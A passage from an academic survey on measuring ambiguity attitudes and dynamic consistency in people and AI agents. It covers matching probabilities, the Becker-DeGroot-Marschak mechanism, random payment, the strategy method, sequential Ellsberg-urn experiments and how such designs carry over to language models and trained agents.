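Suppose an agent would rather win $100 if a new courier delivers on time than win $100 if a coin lands heads. It may like ambiguity, or it may just think the courier will probably be on time. In Ellsberg's urn, an experimenter can assume that people consider black and yellow equally likely, because they have no reason to favour either, but everyday events rarely have this symmetry. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, showed how to measure attitudes to ambiguity without knowing what the agent believes.

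Some elicitation methods measure an event's matching probability, which is the known chance of winning a prize that the agent finds as good as winning the same prize if the event happens. An experimenter can find it with a list of choices between two options. One option is the same in every row, such as winning $100 if a parcel is late. The other pays $100 with a known chance that rises from row to row. If the agent switches to the known chance between 20% and 30%, the matching probability is about 25%. Because both options pay the same prize, the result doesn't depend on how much the agent values money.

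The experimenter divides the possibilities into three events and does this for each event and each pair of events. With invented numbers for the new courier:

| The agent wins if the parcel arrives | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| early | 0.25 |
| on the promised day | 0.40 |
| late | 0.25 |
| early or on the promised day | 0.60 |
| on the promised day or late | 0.60 |
| early or late | 0.45 |

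The average is 0.30 for the single events (*m*ₛ) and 0.55 for the pairs (*m*꜀). The two indices are:

- aversion: *b* = 1 − *m*꜀ − *m*ₛ = 1 − 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.15
- insensitivity: *a* = 3 × [1/3 − (*m*꜀ − *m*ₛ)] = 3 × (1/3 − 0.25) = 0.25

An ambiguity-neutral agent scores zero on both indexes, whatever it believes about the courier. Its probabilities for the three single events add up to 1, so they average 1/3, and those for the pairs add up to 2, so they average 2/3. In the example, the matching probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 0.85, and *b* is the 0.15 needed to reach 1. The insensitivity index measures how weakly the agent responds to changes in likelihood. Going from one event to two adds 1/3 to the probability on average, but the agent's matching probability rises by only 0.25, so a quarter of the change is lost.

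A single index would miss how attitudes to ambiguity vary with the odds. People may like ambiguity about unlikely events and dislike it about likely ones. These attitudes can cancel out in the aversion index, *b*, but the combination shows up in the insensitivity index, *a*. The two indices also respond to different things. In the first version of their paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) had students bet €20 on movements of the Amsterdam stock index, and gave some of the students 25 seconds for each choice. Time pressure raised the average insensitivity index from about 0.15 to 0.34 but had no clear effect on aversion. They conclude that insensitivity reflects how well people understand an uncertain situation more than how they feel about it.

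Neither index describes an agent in general, because its value can depend on how the experimenter divides the possible outcomes into events. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a version of Ellsberg's urn in which the balls are also numbered from 1 to 90, with 1 to 30 on the red balls. If the experimenter divides the draw into red, odd but not red, and even but not red, each event covers 30 balls, so nothing is ambiguous and both indices are zero. If the experimenter divides it by colour instead, a maxmin agent that is sure the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2 has matching probabilities of 1/3 for red and 1/6 each for black and yellow. Its matching probabilities for pairs of colours are 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/2 for each of the others. The same agent's aversion index is then 2/9 instead of zero.

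### Naming a price

An experimenter can also ask what a gamble is worth to an agent. In an ordinary sale, the agent would have a reason to ask for too much. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a mechanism in 1964 that removes this reason:

1. The agent receives a gamble and names the lowest price at which it would sell.
2. A random device generates an offer.
3. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the agent sells and receives the full offer. Otherwise, it plays the gamble.

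The price the agent names determines whether it sells the gamble, but not how much it receives. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, explain why an expected-utility agent should name its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values exactly as much as the gamble. Suppose this is $40. If the agent names $50 instead, the result changes only when the offer is between $40 and $50, and then the agent keeps a gamble it would rather have sold. If it names $30, the result changes only when the offer is between $30 and $40, and then it sells for less than the gamble is worth to it. For all other offers, the result is the same as if it had named $40, and by the independence axiom these shared results should not affect the decision.

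The mechanism depends on that last step. In *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, Karni and Safra (1987) proved that the mechanism elicits certainty equivalents if and only if the agent's preferences follow expected utility. Suppose an agent multiplies each dollar by the square of its chance of getting at least that dollar. It values a 50% chance of $100 at 0.25 × $100 = $25, so it prefers a certain $30. The agent owns this gamble and will be offered either $5 or $30 for it, with equal probability.

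If the agent truthfully names $25, it gets $30 half the time and plays the gamble otherwise. This gives it a 75% chance of at least $30 and a 25% chance of $100, which it values at 0.5625 × $30 + 0.0625 × $70 = $21.25. If it names $40, it always plays the gamble, which it values at $25, so it does better by overstating its price. The agent liked the $30 because it was certain, and the random offer removes that certainty. If the offer were equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the agent would do best to name about $38, although its certainty equivalent would still be $25.

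Like Karni and Safra's theorem, the example assumes that the agent treats the whole procedure as a single lottery. Loomes and colleagues report Uzi Segal's argument that an agent may also misreport its values if it evaluates the procedure in stages.

Prices can also put two gambles in the wrong order. Many people choose a good chance of a modest prize over a small chance of a large one, but name a higher price for the second gamble. Karni and Safra showed that the mechanism could produce such preference reversals even if the person has a consistent ranking, but this is probably not the main reason for them. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude that people give more weight to the payoffs when they name a price than when they choose. Loomes and colleagues point out that this study used a different payment mechanism and found reversals both among subjects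 who had money at stake and among those who answered hypothetically. An agent's prices may therefore be a poor guide to its choices even when it has no reason to misreport them.

These problems arise when the odds are known, and ambiguity aversion alone need not cause the one that Karni and Safra identified. Suppose a maxmin agent follows expected utility whenever the odds are known. The mechanism combines the ambiguous gamble with amounts of money that are the same in every state of the world. The worst case for the gamble is therefore also the worst case for the whole procedure, whatever price the agent names, so the agent has no reason to misstate its value for the gamble.

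Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, used the mechanism to see how people value ambiguous odds. They asked 200 people in Britain to price lottery tickets that paid £2 or nothing. Some participants saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others as a word, such as "likely". When the chance was medium or high, those who saw words named lower prices, even if they had translated the words into the intended numbers. Both groups used the same mechanism, so the difference between their prices is probably more reliable than the prices themselves.

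Other ways of asking for a price are less well justified. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026), in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*, published 4,486 decisions in which people said how much they would stake on a draw from an urn. Those who offered more were more likely to take part, and they paid what they had offered. A person could therefore gain by offering less than the bet was worth to them, and how much less depended on what they expected others to offer. For this reason, Kratochvíl and colleagues warn that the stakes are only a rough measure of value.

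### Paying for one question

Experimenters usually ask each person several questions and pay for one picked at random, as Bodenberger and Thommes and the stock-index experiment did. Paying for every question would let people offset one bet with another. But random payment gives them another way to do this, so the coin toss Raiffa used to argue against ambiguity aversion is also a practical problem for experimenters.

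Suppose one bag holds a red and a blue chip, and another holds two chips whose colours nobody reveals. The experimenter asks two questions:

- Would you rather win €10 if a red chip comes out of the known bag, or €10.20 if a red chip comes out of the unknown bag?
- Would you rather win €10 if a blue chip comes out of the known bag, or €10.20 if a blue chip comes out of the unknown bag?

A strongly ambiguity-averse agent that treats each question on its own gives up the extra 20 cents and chooses the known bag twice. But if a fair coin decides which answer counts, choosing the unknown bag twice is better. The agent then wins with a red chip if the coin picks the first question, and with a blue chip if it picks the second. Whatever the bag contains, this gives it a 50% chance of €10.20, while choosing the known bag twice gives it a 50% chance of €10. An ambiguity-averse agent that considers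 the questions together can therefore make the same choices as an ambiguity-neutral one.

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether people do this, using these bags and stakes. One group picked a colour to bet on and then chose once between the bags, and about 50% took the known bag. The other groups answered two or six questions, knowing that only one would count, and between 25% and 29% took the known bag for both colours. From this difference, Baillon, Halevy and Li estimate that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined the questions and half treated each one separately.

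Random answers would produce similar figures, since people tossing a coin would choose the known bag half the time in a single question and a quarter of the time in both of two questions. But they would also choose every combination equally often, whereas the subjects' most common combination was the unknown bag both times.

Some theorists had hoped that picking the question before people answer would solve the problem. If the question that counts is already in a sealed envelope, a person might evaluate the bet separately for each possible envelope and have nothing to hedge. In the experiment, 28.7% of the subjects who drew envelopes first chose the known bag twice, compared with 25.3% when the random draw came last, a difference well within chance. In a follow-up study with 215 subjects, the experimenter filled the unknown bag only after the envelopes had been drawn. Random payment still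 seemed to lower measured ambiguity aversion by about 11 percentage points, but the pandemic cut the study short and the evidence is weak (p = 0.093).

Asking a single question avoids hedging but reveals little. Someone who takes the unknown bag may be neutral toward ambiguity, like it, think one colour is more likely, or dislike ambiguity by less than 20 cents' worth. An experimenter needs several questions to tell these apart or to calculate the two indices. With software, the experimenter can put each question to a fresh copy of the agent without showing it the others, so it can't hedge across them. Listing all the questions in one prompt and promising to pay for one would make hedging possible again.

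### Choices made in advance

In the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, participants say in advance what they would choose at every decision point they might reach. The experimenter then runs the experiment and carries out the choice for the point reached. In the two-stage urn, the question would be "If the ball is not yellow, do you bet on red or black?" The alternative is to draw the ball first and ask only those who learn that it is not yellow.

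The strategy method gets an answer from every subject, including those whose ball is yellow, who would give no answer if the experimenter waited until the decision point to ask. This makes it especially useful for situations that rarely occur. But the answers show what people would do in the moment only if being at the decision point makes no difference. That assumption holds for an agent that always follows its plans, but whether it holds for the subjects is the question being studied here.

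The method also changes the problem, because the experimenter carries out the agent's answer and so commits the agent to it. If yellow wins $100, even the sophisticated maxmin agent, which expects to bet on red if left free, will answer "black", since it no longer has to rely on its later self. An agent that answers as though it had already heard "not yellow" would say "red". Without further evidence, the experimenter can't tell which way the agent approached the question. If it considered the tree as a whole, the strategy method correctly measures its plan, but that plan may not predict what the agent would do if left free.

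An observer needs several measurements to tell the types of agent apart. The table below covers the urn in which yellow wins $100, plus one column for the version in which yellow pays nothing. The expected-utility agent thinks that 40 balls are black and 20 are yellow. The other three are maxmin agents that consider every mixture possible.

| Agent | Preferred plan | Action after "not yellow" | Highest price for being bound to black | Action if yellow pays nothing |
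|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility | black | black | $0 | black |
| Naive | black | red | $0 | red |
| Sophisticated | black | red | $33.33 | red |
| Resolute | black | black | $0 | red |

All four agents have the same plan, so asking for it doesn't reveal an agent's type. The action separates the agents that keep the plan from those that drop it, and the price then separates the sophisticated agent from the naive one. The expected-utility and resolute agents still look identical, but changing the yellow prize is one way to distinguish them. When yellow pays nothing, the resolute agent makes a new plan and bets on red, while the expected-utility agent still bets on black because it thinks black is more likely.

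### Random error

The table assumes that agents choose without error. People often answer the same question differently a few minutes later, and a language model may do so on the next run. Such errors can make an agent that otherwise follows expected utility appear to violate independence.

In the common ratio choices described earlier, the agent chooses first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. If the utility of $3,000 is 10 and that of $4,000 is 11.25, the expected utilities are 10 and 9 in the first pair and 2.5 and 2.25 in the second. The agent should take the $3,000 option both times, but that option's advantage is four times as large in the first pair.

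Suppose that each time the agent chooses, it misjudges this advantage by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then takes the $3,000 option 84% of the time in the first pair but 60% of the time in the second, because the same error matters more when the options are close. If the errors are independent, the agent shows the common ratio effect 34% of the time (0.84 × 0.40) and the opposite pattern 10% of the time (0.16 × 0.60). An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for a systematic violation.

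Ellsberg's bets are less vulnerable to this error. If an agent assigns a single probability to each colour, red and black differ in probability by the same amount as "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The error therefore changes both choices equally often, and the usual Ellsberg pattern should be no more common than its opposite.

Christina McGranaghan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to test for the common ratio effect with valuations instead of choices. Participants state what sure amount is exactly as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and what amount, won with a 25% chance, is exactly as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected-utility agent gives the same amount both times, and errors around that amount should tend to cancel out. They found little evidence of a systematic common ratio effect in these valuations, which seemed to overturn decades of results.

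*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that valuations can mislead too, because an error that averages zero in utility need not average zero in dollars. For example, suppose an amount's utility is its square root, and the agent misjudges an option's utility by 5, with equal probability in either direction. Both valuations would be $2,560 without errors, but with them the first averages $2,585. In the second question, the agent wins the amount only a quarter of the time, so its utility has to change four times as much to offset the same error, and the average valuation is $2,960. The difference again looks like a common ratio effect, though the agent's underlying preferences obey independence.

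Their remedy is to compare majorities. An agent counts as preferring an option if it chooses that option more than half the time, and expected utility requires the same preference in both pairs. The noisy agent above passes this test because it takes the $3,000 option 84% of the time in one pair and 60% in the other. Among 143 experiments from an earlier survey, 41% still showed a common ratio effect by this standard, and 7% showed the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the two were equally common, at 10% each. Part of the disagreement arises because earlier researchers mostly tested combinations of amounts and odds that were likely to produce the effect.

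The majority test is harder to interpret when applied to a group of people, because they may have several different preferences that the majority answer doesn't show. It suits a language model better, because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times.

### When there is no preference to find

All the methods so far assume that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Truman Bewley dropped this assumption in 1986 in a model of choice under ambiguity. His agent, like the undecided one in the two-stage urn, prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in the agent's set. Bewley added that an agent with no preference keeps what it already has.

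An agent may find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. If forced to choose, it still picks one, and its choice can look like a preference or like indifference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains how the small-improvement test can separate indifference from incomparability. Suppose an agent prefers neither *A* nor *B*, and *A*+ is a slightly better version of *A*. If *A* and *B* were equally good, the agent would have to prefer *A*+ to *B*. If it still has no preference between *A*+ and *B*, then *A* and *B* are incomparable.

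Suppose an agent of Bewley's kind is sure that the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and treats each dollar as one unit of utility. It has no preference between $100 on red, which is worth $33.33, and $100 on black, which is worth between $16.67 and $50. It still has no preference if the prize on black rises to $101. It definitely prefers black only when the prize on black exceeds $200, and definitely prefers red only when that prize is below $66.67. An agent that thinks 30 balls are black, and so is indifferent between the two $100 bets, would prefer black if its prize rose to $101.

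This agent has no single matching probability for black either, because it can't rank the bet against any known chance between 1/6 and 1/2. A list of choices will still produce a number, since the agent has to switch somewhere. If it always switches at the lower end of the range, its aversion index is 2/9, the same as for the maxmin agent above. If it switches in the middle, the index is 0, and at the upper end it is −2/9, which would suggest it likes ambiguity. The index then reflects how the agent chooses between options it can't rank, and the agent may make those choices differently when it acts.

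Random error complicates the small-improvement test, because a noisy but indifferent agent may also pick *B* over *A*+ fairly often. Repeating the test with larger improvements to *A* helps distinguish this agent from one that picks at random whenever it lacks a preference. The noisy agent should pick the improved *A* more and more often as the improvement grows. The other agent should keep picking at random until the improvement is large enough for it to prefer the improved *A*, and then switch abruptly to picking it. The experimenter could also allow "no preference" as an answer, though this would still be only a stated preference.

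Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise incomparable options. A program that combines several goals into one score has to rank every pair of options or call them equal. Another kind of program lists every option that can't be improved on one goal without a loss on another. It doesn't rank the options on its list, so it can't tell equal options from incomparable ones. The argument concerns conflicts between goals, such as safety and speed, and Wang sets aside choices that are hard only because information is missing. Wang also acknowledges that the argument does not apply directly to language models, because they can discuss competing goals and say that a choice is hard. To find out whether a model that says so really lacks a preference, an experimenter would have to improve one of the options and watch what the model picks.

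## What people do in sequential-choice experiments

An agent whose plan conflicts with its later preference can in theory respond in several ways. Experimenters have tried to find out which response people choose, first with known odds and later with versions of Ellsberg's urn. The experiments with known odds matter here because people may also drop plans for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

### Four principles behind independence

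The common ratio effect shows that someone violates independence, but not which part of it they reject. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, split the axiom into four principles of dynamic choice that an experimenter can test one at a time. With the amounts from the earlier example in place of theirs, the principles link five problems:

1. Choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000.
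2. Face a draw that ends the game with nothing 75% of the time. If the game goes on, make the choice in problem 1.
3. Face the same draw, but make the choice before it. The choice takes effect only if the game goes on.
4. Choose between two complete gambles. Both begin with the 75% risk of nothing, and they end with one or the other of the options in problem 1.
5. Choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000.

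| Problems compared | Principle | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | separability | a risk that the agent has already survived |
| 2 and 3 | timing independence | choosing after the draw or before it |
| 3 and 4 | frame independence | seeing a decision inside a tree or two complete gambles |
| 4 and 5 | reduction | whether the risk comes in one stage or two |

Someone who obeys all four principles ranks the options the same way in problems 1 and 5, as independence requires. Anyone who shows the common ratio effect must therefore break at least one of them, and the types of agent described earlier break different ones. Naive and sophisticated agents violate timing independence because they take the certain $3,000 in problem 2, as they do in problem 1, but take the chance at $4,000 if they have to choose before the draw. A resolute agent takes the chance at $4,000 in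 both problems 2 and 3, so it violates separability.

Cubitt and colleagues gave different problems to different groups and used real money. This avoided the usual practice of paying for one question out of several, which assumes something about how people treat risks that come in stages. Timing independence was the principle that failed, as people chose differently depending on whether they decided before or after the draw.

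In problem 3 people commit to a binding plan, while in problem 2 they choose when the moment arrives, so this comparison is between a plan and an in-the-moment action. The result is also a direct reason for caution about the strategy method, which replaces problem 2 with problem 3. But the odds were known throughout. The comparison was also between groups, so it can't show how many individuals would have departed from their own plans.

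Nebout and Dubois, in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, instead gave the same subjects several problems of this sort, varying the amounts and the probabilities. They found that the level of the probabilities plays an important role in violations of reduction. Which principle subjects violate may therefore depend on the numbers in the problem, so results from one set of numbers are weak evidence of which principle an agent rejects.

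### Gambles that people play through

The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer, Rachel Barkan and their colleagues compared people's plans with their actions. They asked people whether they planned to accept a second gamble if they won the first, and whether they planned to accept it if they lost. The subjects then played the first gamble and chose again. In 1999 Barkan and Busemeyer reported that after a win, people tended to turn down gambles they had planned to accept, and after a loss, they tended to accept gambles they had planned to refuse. They attributed this to a shift in the reference point from which people judge gains and losses.

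None of the three types of agent captures this well, because their reversals do not depend on how it feels to win or lose. Those feelings can also make separability fail. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) defines separability as behaviour that doesn't depend on history or on events that can no longer occur, and gives the effect of emotions on risk-taking as one reason to doubt it.

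Evidence from outside the laboratory is hard to interpret. Thierry Post and colleagues found in 2008 that contestants on the game show *Deal or No Deal* took different risks depending on their earlier luck. However, contestants with different histories don't face essentially the same decision, so something other than their history could explain the difference.

### Sorting people into types

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to find out how individuals deal with their own inconsistency. One of their decision trees starts with a choice between two branches:

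- Down gives a slightly improved version of a 25% chance of £30.
- Up gives a 25% chance of reaching a second decision, between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50.

Someone might initially prefer a 20% chance of £50 to the improved chance of £30, but take the certain £30 at the second decision. A naive person with these preferences goes up, intending to gamble, and then takes the £30. This gives them a 25% chance of £30 without the improvement, which is worse than the branch they turned down. A sophisticated person foresees this and goes down. A resolute person goes up and gambles as planned.

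Hey and Lotito note that people who answer the same question twice give different answers about 25 to 35% of the time, so one pass through the tree would not be enough to classify anybody. They gave 50 students at the University of York 12 trees, in three sets of four with different amounts and odds. The students bid for each tree and made the decisions in it, which gave 24 observations per person.

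The bids can distinguish naive from sophisticated people even when both make the same decisions. Suppose the improved option is unavailable, so the tree has only a 75% risk of getting nothing, followed by a choice between £30 and the gamble. Both types take the £30 if they reach the choice, but the naive person bids as though buying a 20% chance of £50, while the sophisticated person bids for a 25% chance of £30.

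Hey and Lotito fitted a model of each type to each student's bids and decisions, allowing for errors, and assigned the student to the type that fitted best. They classified most students as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated. Different assumptions about the shape of the students' preferences could have changed the classification of only two students.

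The incentives were weak, though, because most students were not paid according to their choices. Students bid in groups of five, and after they had played all the trees, a random draw picked one tree for each group. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and received that tree's outcome, while the other four left with only their £20 fee. The method also assigned a type to every student, including any who followed expected utility. These students have no conflict between plan and action, so all three types would make the same choices and the label would mean little.

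A later experiment had different results. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) had people divide a sum of money in two successive decisions with a chance event in between. They added a fourth type, the myopic person, who doesn't look ahead to the second decision. Most subjects were resolute, a sizeable minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic.

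### Ellsberg's urn with news

In the experiments on ambiguity, subjects choose before and after learning something about the draw. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, used a bucket with 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in unknown proportion. Ninety subjects in Mannheim, nearly all students, answered four questions:

- Would you rather bet on "yellow or green" or on "blue or green"?
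- Would you rather bet on yellow or on blue?
- The last two questions repeated these choices, with the condition "if you learn that the drawn ball is not green".

Every winning bet paid €4, and each question had its own draw. Once green is ruled out, "yellow or green" can win only on yellow, so the last two questions offer the same pair of bets. A consequentialist gives the same answer to both, while a dynamically consistent person keeps their answers from the first two questions. Someone with the usual Ellsberg preferences picks "blue or green" and yellow in the first two questions, so they can't be both consequentialist and dynamically consistent.

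Six subjects said that they had no preference in at least one question, and Dominiak and colleagues left them out. Of the remaining 84, 46 were ambiguity averse, and they divided as follows:

- 35 were consequentialist but not dynamically consistent
- 6 were dynamically consistent but not consequentialist
- 5 were neither

Part of this difference comes from the questions, because random answers would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. But chance does not explain all of it. Among the 52 subjects who were averse or attracted to ambiguity, 79% were consequentialist and only 12% were dynamically consistent, well below the 25% expected from random answers.

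Of the 35 averse consequentialists, 83% bet on yellow after the news, as prior-by-prior updating predicts for an ambiguity-averse agent, and the rest bet on blue, as maximum-likelihood updating predicts. Another 32 subjects looked ambiguity neutral in the first two questions, but 11 of them later violated at least one of the two principles. An ordinary Ellsberg test would have classed these 11 as expected-utility agents.

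Subjects in this experiment marked all four answers on one sheet and only imagined learning that the ball was not green. The payment rule may also have favoured consequentialism. If a green ball came up for either of the last two questions, the experimenters drew again until they got another colour, so green could never pay. Mark Machina's agent continues to count what it would have won on a branch that is now closed, but in these questions the green branch offered no winnings.

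In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (2021), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had 157 subjects in Rotterdam bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag, for a prize of €10. The bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each set of 100 contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion that was the same for both sets. Subjects first chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. They then learned whether the drawn card was odd or even and chose a colour again.

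Before learning whether the card is odd or even, a subject can cancel out the ambiguity by betting on blue if it is odd and yellow if it is even. If the 100 odd cards and the 100 even cards each include *M* blue ones, this bet wins with *M* + (67 − *M*) = 67 of the 200 cards, whatever *M* is. Betting on red both times wins with 66. But once the subject learns that the card is odd, blue wins with an unknown *M* of the 100 odd cards and red with 33. An ambiguity-averse consequentialist should therefore plan the blue-and-yellow hedge and then switch to red.

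Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects who hedged did this. Separate questions about another bag had identified 51 subjects as ambiguity averse, and 22 of them chose a hedge. After the news, 17 of the 22 switched to red and four kept to the plan. Among ambiguity-neutral subjects who chose the same hedge, only 10% switched to red. This comparison is the most direct human evidence linking the reversal to ambiguity aversion, because subjects with different attitudes to ambiguity went through the same steps.

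Even so, the 17 did not strictly abandon a plan. Each subject had drawn a sealed envelope at the start that determined which decision would count. If it held the first decision, the original bets stood whatever the subject chose later. Otherwise, only the new choice mattered. A subject could therefore treat the second choice as a separate question. Subjects also didn't know that a second choice was coming, so the experiment can't distinguish naive people from sophisticated ones. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest telling subjects in advance as a next step.

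At first sight, the two experiments disagree about how often people are dynamically consistent:

| | Dominiak and colleagues | Bleichrodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects analysed | 84 | 157 |
| Ambiguity averse | 55% | 32% |
| Consequentialist, all subjects | 77% | 73% |
| Dynamically consistent, all subjects | 32% | 66% |
| Dynamically consistent, ambiguity averse | 13% | 53% |

Most of the gap comes from 43 people in Rotterdam who bet on red for both odd and even cards. The hedge beats this by one card in 200, or about five cents, and some subjects may not have thought it worth working out why. Someone who starts with red twice and stays with red counts as dynamically consistent but has never faced a conflict. If these choices don't count, dynamic consistency falls to 39% overall and 18% among the ambiguity averse, close to the Mannheim figures. An ambiguity-averse choice cost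 about five cents in Rotterdam and nothing in Mannheim, which may be why fewer people in Rotterdam appeared averse.

### Sorting people into types under ambiguity

Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, estimated types when the odds are unknown. His 58 subjects watched a Bingo Blower, a transparent device that kept 20 red, blue and yellow balls constantly moving, so they could see the colours but could hardly count the balls. In each of 60 problems, a subject divided a budget of tokens among the three colours, and only the tokens on the winning colour would pay. The computer then announced, for example, that the ball was not blue. Tokens on blue were lost, and the subject could move the others between red and yellow. One of the 60 problems paid real money.

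The types allocate their tokens differently. Resolute subjects leave the remaining tokens where they are. In Georgalos's example of an ambiguity-averse agent, the naive type moves towards an equal split after the news. The sophisticated type expects this kind of change, so it puts more on the less likely colour from the start and later moves tokens towards the more likely one.

About half of the subjects fitted expected utility. Of the others, most fitted the sophisticated type, a few the naive type and very few the resolute type. Georgalos did not ask subjects to predict their own later allocations, so "sophisticated" means only that a model of someone who works backwards through the problem fitted a subject's allocations better than the other models did. These subjects may have used a simpler rule that leads to similar allocations.

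Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, had people make two successive allocations with unknown odds, and paid one group but not the other. A significant proportion of subjects showed no dynamic inconsistency, because they fitted the resolute, sophisticated or expected-utility type. Myopic behaviour was slightly more common without payment. In most unpaid cases, people also seemed to treat the ambiguity as ordinary risk. If so, leaving subjects unpaid can remove the attitude to ambiguity that the experimenter wants to measure.

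### Why the shares of types differ

Hey and Lotito found few sophisticated people, and Hey and Panaccione found mostly resolute ones. Georgalos found that sophisticated people outnumbered the other types among those who departed from expected utility. The results may differ because the odds were unknown only in Georgalos's experiment. Perhaps people think ahead more carefully when they don't know the odds, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show this.

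Dembo and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison of risk and ambiguity for single decisions. They analysed two versions of one portfolio task, with different subjects in each, and found choices about as consistent with expected utility under ambiguity as under risk, though ambiguity left more scope for other theories to explain behaviour. A sequential version, using the same decision tree with known and unknown odds, would show how much of the difference between the type studies comes from ambiguity.

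The format probably matters as well. Someone dividing tokens can shift a few of them, and how a small shift is classified depends on the model, whereas a choice between £30 and a gamble is all or nothing. Leaving an allocation alone may reflect resolve or laziness. The list of types matters too. Georgalos had a separate category for expected utility, but Hey and Lotito did not, so their naive or resolute groups could include people with no conflict to resolve.

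Practice is a less convincing explanation. Georgalos's subjects faced sixty similar problems, so they had many chances to notice that they kept changing their allocations. But Hey and Lotito's students had 15 minutes with each set of four trees and could practise as often as they liked, and few became sophisticated. The shares seem specific to their tasks and give little reason to expect any one type in a new setting.

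### What carries over to an AI agent

An experimenter can give all these trees to a language model with few changes. Hey and Lotito's tree is especially useful because the three types of chooser end up with different outcomes, so the experimenter can tell an agent's type without asking it. The five problems behind the common ratio effect are also more informative with a model, because fresh copies of the same model can answer them separately, whereas Cubitt and colleagues could compare only different groups of people.

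Fresh copies of a model can't be used to test whether it keeps its plans, because a copy that has never seen a plan has no plan to break. If one copy says it would bet on blue and another, told that the card is odd, bets on red, the two answers show only that the model responds differently to the two situations. To test whether it keeps a plan, the experimenter has to leave the plan in the text the model reads before acting, but then the model may repeat its earlier answer simply because it is there. Running the test both with and without the plan in the text shows how much difference the plan makes, whereas an experimenter can't remove a person's memory of a plan.

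Repeated runs solve a problem that limited several of the human studies. Bleichrodt and colleagues saw each subject choose only after an odd card or only after an even one, so they had to assume that the subject would have chosen the same way after the other kind of card. The group figures supported this assumption (51% chose red after odd cards and 46% after even ones), but nobody could check it for individuals. In Hey and Lotito's experiment, chance would have kept many students from reaching the second decision, so the experimenters secretly fixed the random draws, a deception they admit "to our shame". With a language model, an experimenter can restore the same text and run the model from the decision point hundreds of times after each piece of news. If the agent also uses tools, the experimenter has to restore its files and the state of any programs it was using.

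Such runs measure a single decision policy, while the human figures may combine people who always keep their plans with people who never do. A result for one model is therefore not evidence about how other models behave.

Payment is the hardest part of these experiments to reproduce with AI models. A €10 prize gives a student a reason to think about the bet, but a model usually receives nothing, so its choice is still hypothetical. The unpaid session run by Caferra and colleagues suggests that the lack of payment could affect choices about ambiguity in particular, at least in people. An experimenter can instead make the choice affect the agent's task, for example by requiring it to finish a job with whichever unreliable tool it chose, but it is unclear whether a model treats that as a stake in the way a person treats money.

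## Agents built or trained with a known attitude to uncertainty

Researchers can independently check a measurement of ambiguity aversion in a software agent, but not in a person. If they write the agent's decision rule themselves, or train the agent and then observe its choices in every situation that can arise, they know its decision policy and can see whether an elicitation method recovers it.

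The agents researchers have built this way are far simpler than language models. They choose between urns or levers and can't say what they prefer, so their answer to a separate, hypothetical problem is the closest thing to a stated preference.

### Learning to avoid the unfamiliar

Ordinary training tends to produce agents with no special attitude to ambiguity. In meta-training, an agent with memory plays many short tasks drawn at random from some family, such as repeated choices between two urns whose contents change between episodes. The agent sees the results of its choices but not the hidden contents, and training adjusts it to maximize its average earnings. It earns most if it starts from how common each kind of urn is and updates by Bayes' rule, so a fully trained agent acts as though it did this calculation, whether or not it does. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out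 in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that such an agent is neutral toward risk, because training counts only average earnings, and neutral toward ambiguity, because it acts in new situations as if it knew the odds.

Grau-Moya and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, produced other attitudes by changing what the agent experiences in training. To produce attitudes to risk, they made the probabilities of outcomes in the simulated environment depend on the agent's value estimates. If *T*(*o*) is the normal probability of an outcome and *V*(*o*) is the agent's estimate of its value, the altered environment produces that outcome with a probability proportional to *T*(*o*) · exp(β*V*(*o*)). A negative β makes bad outcomes more common than normal. When β is small, the agent learns to value an option at roughly its average reward plus β times the variance, so a negative β makes it avoid variable rewards.

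To respond to ambiguity, the agent needed a way to detect unfamiliar situations. Grau-Moya and colleagues separately trained an ensemble of 20 agents on urns of ten marbles, in which white marbles were worth 0, red −1 and green +1. The 20 agents should agree on the value of urns containing only these colours. When an urn contained a colour they had never seen, their valuations differed, and the differences grew with the number of unfamiliar marbles.

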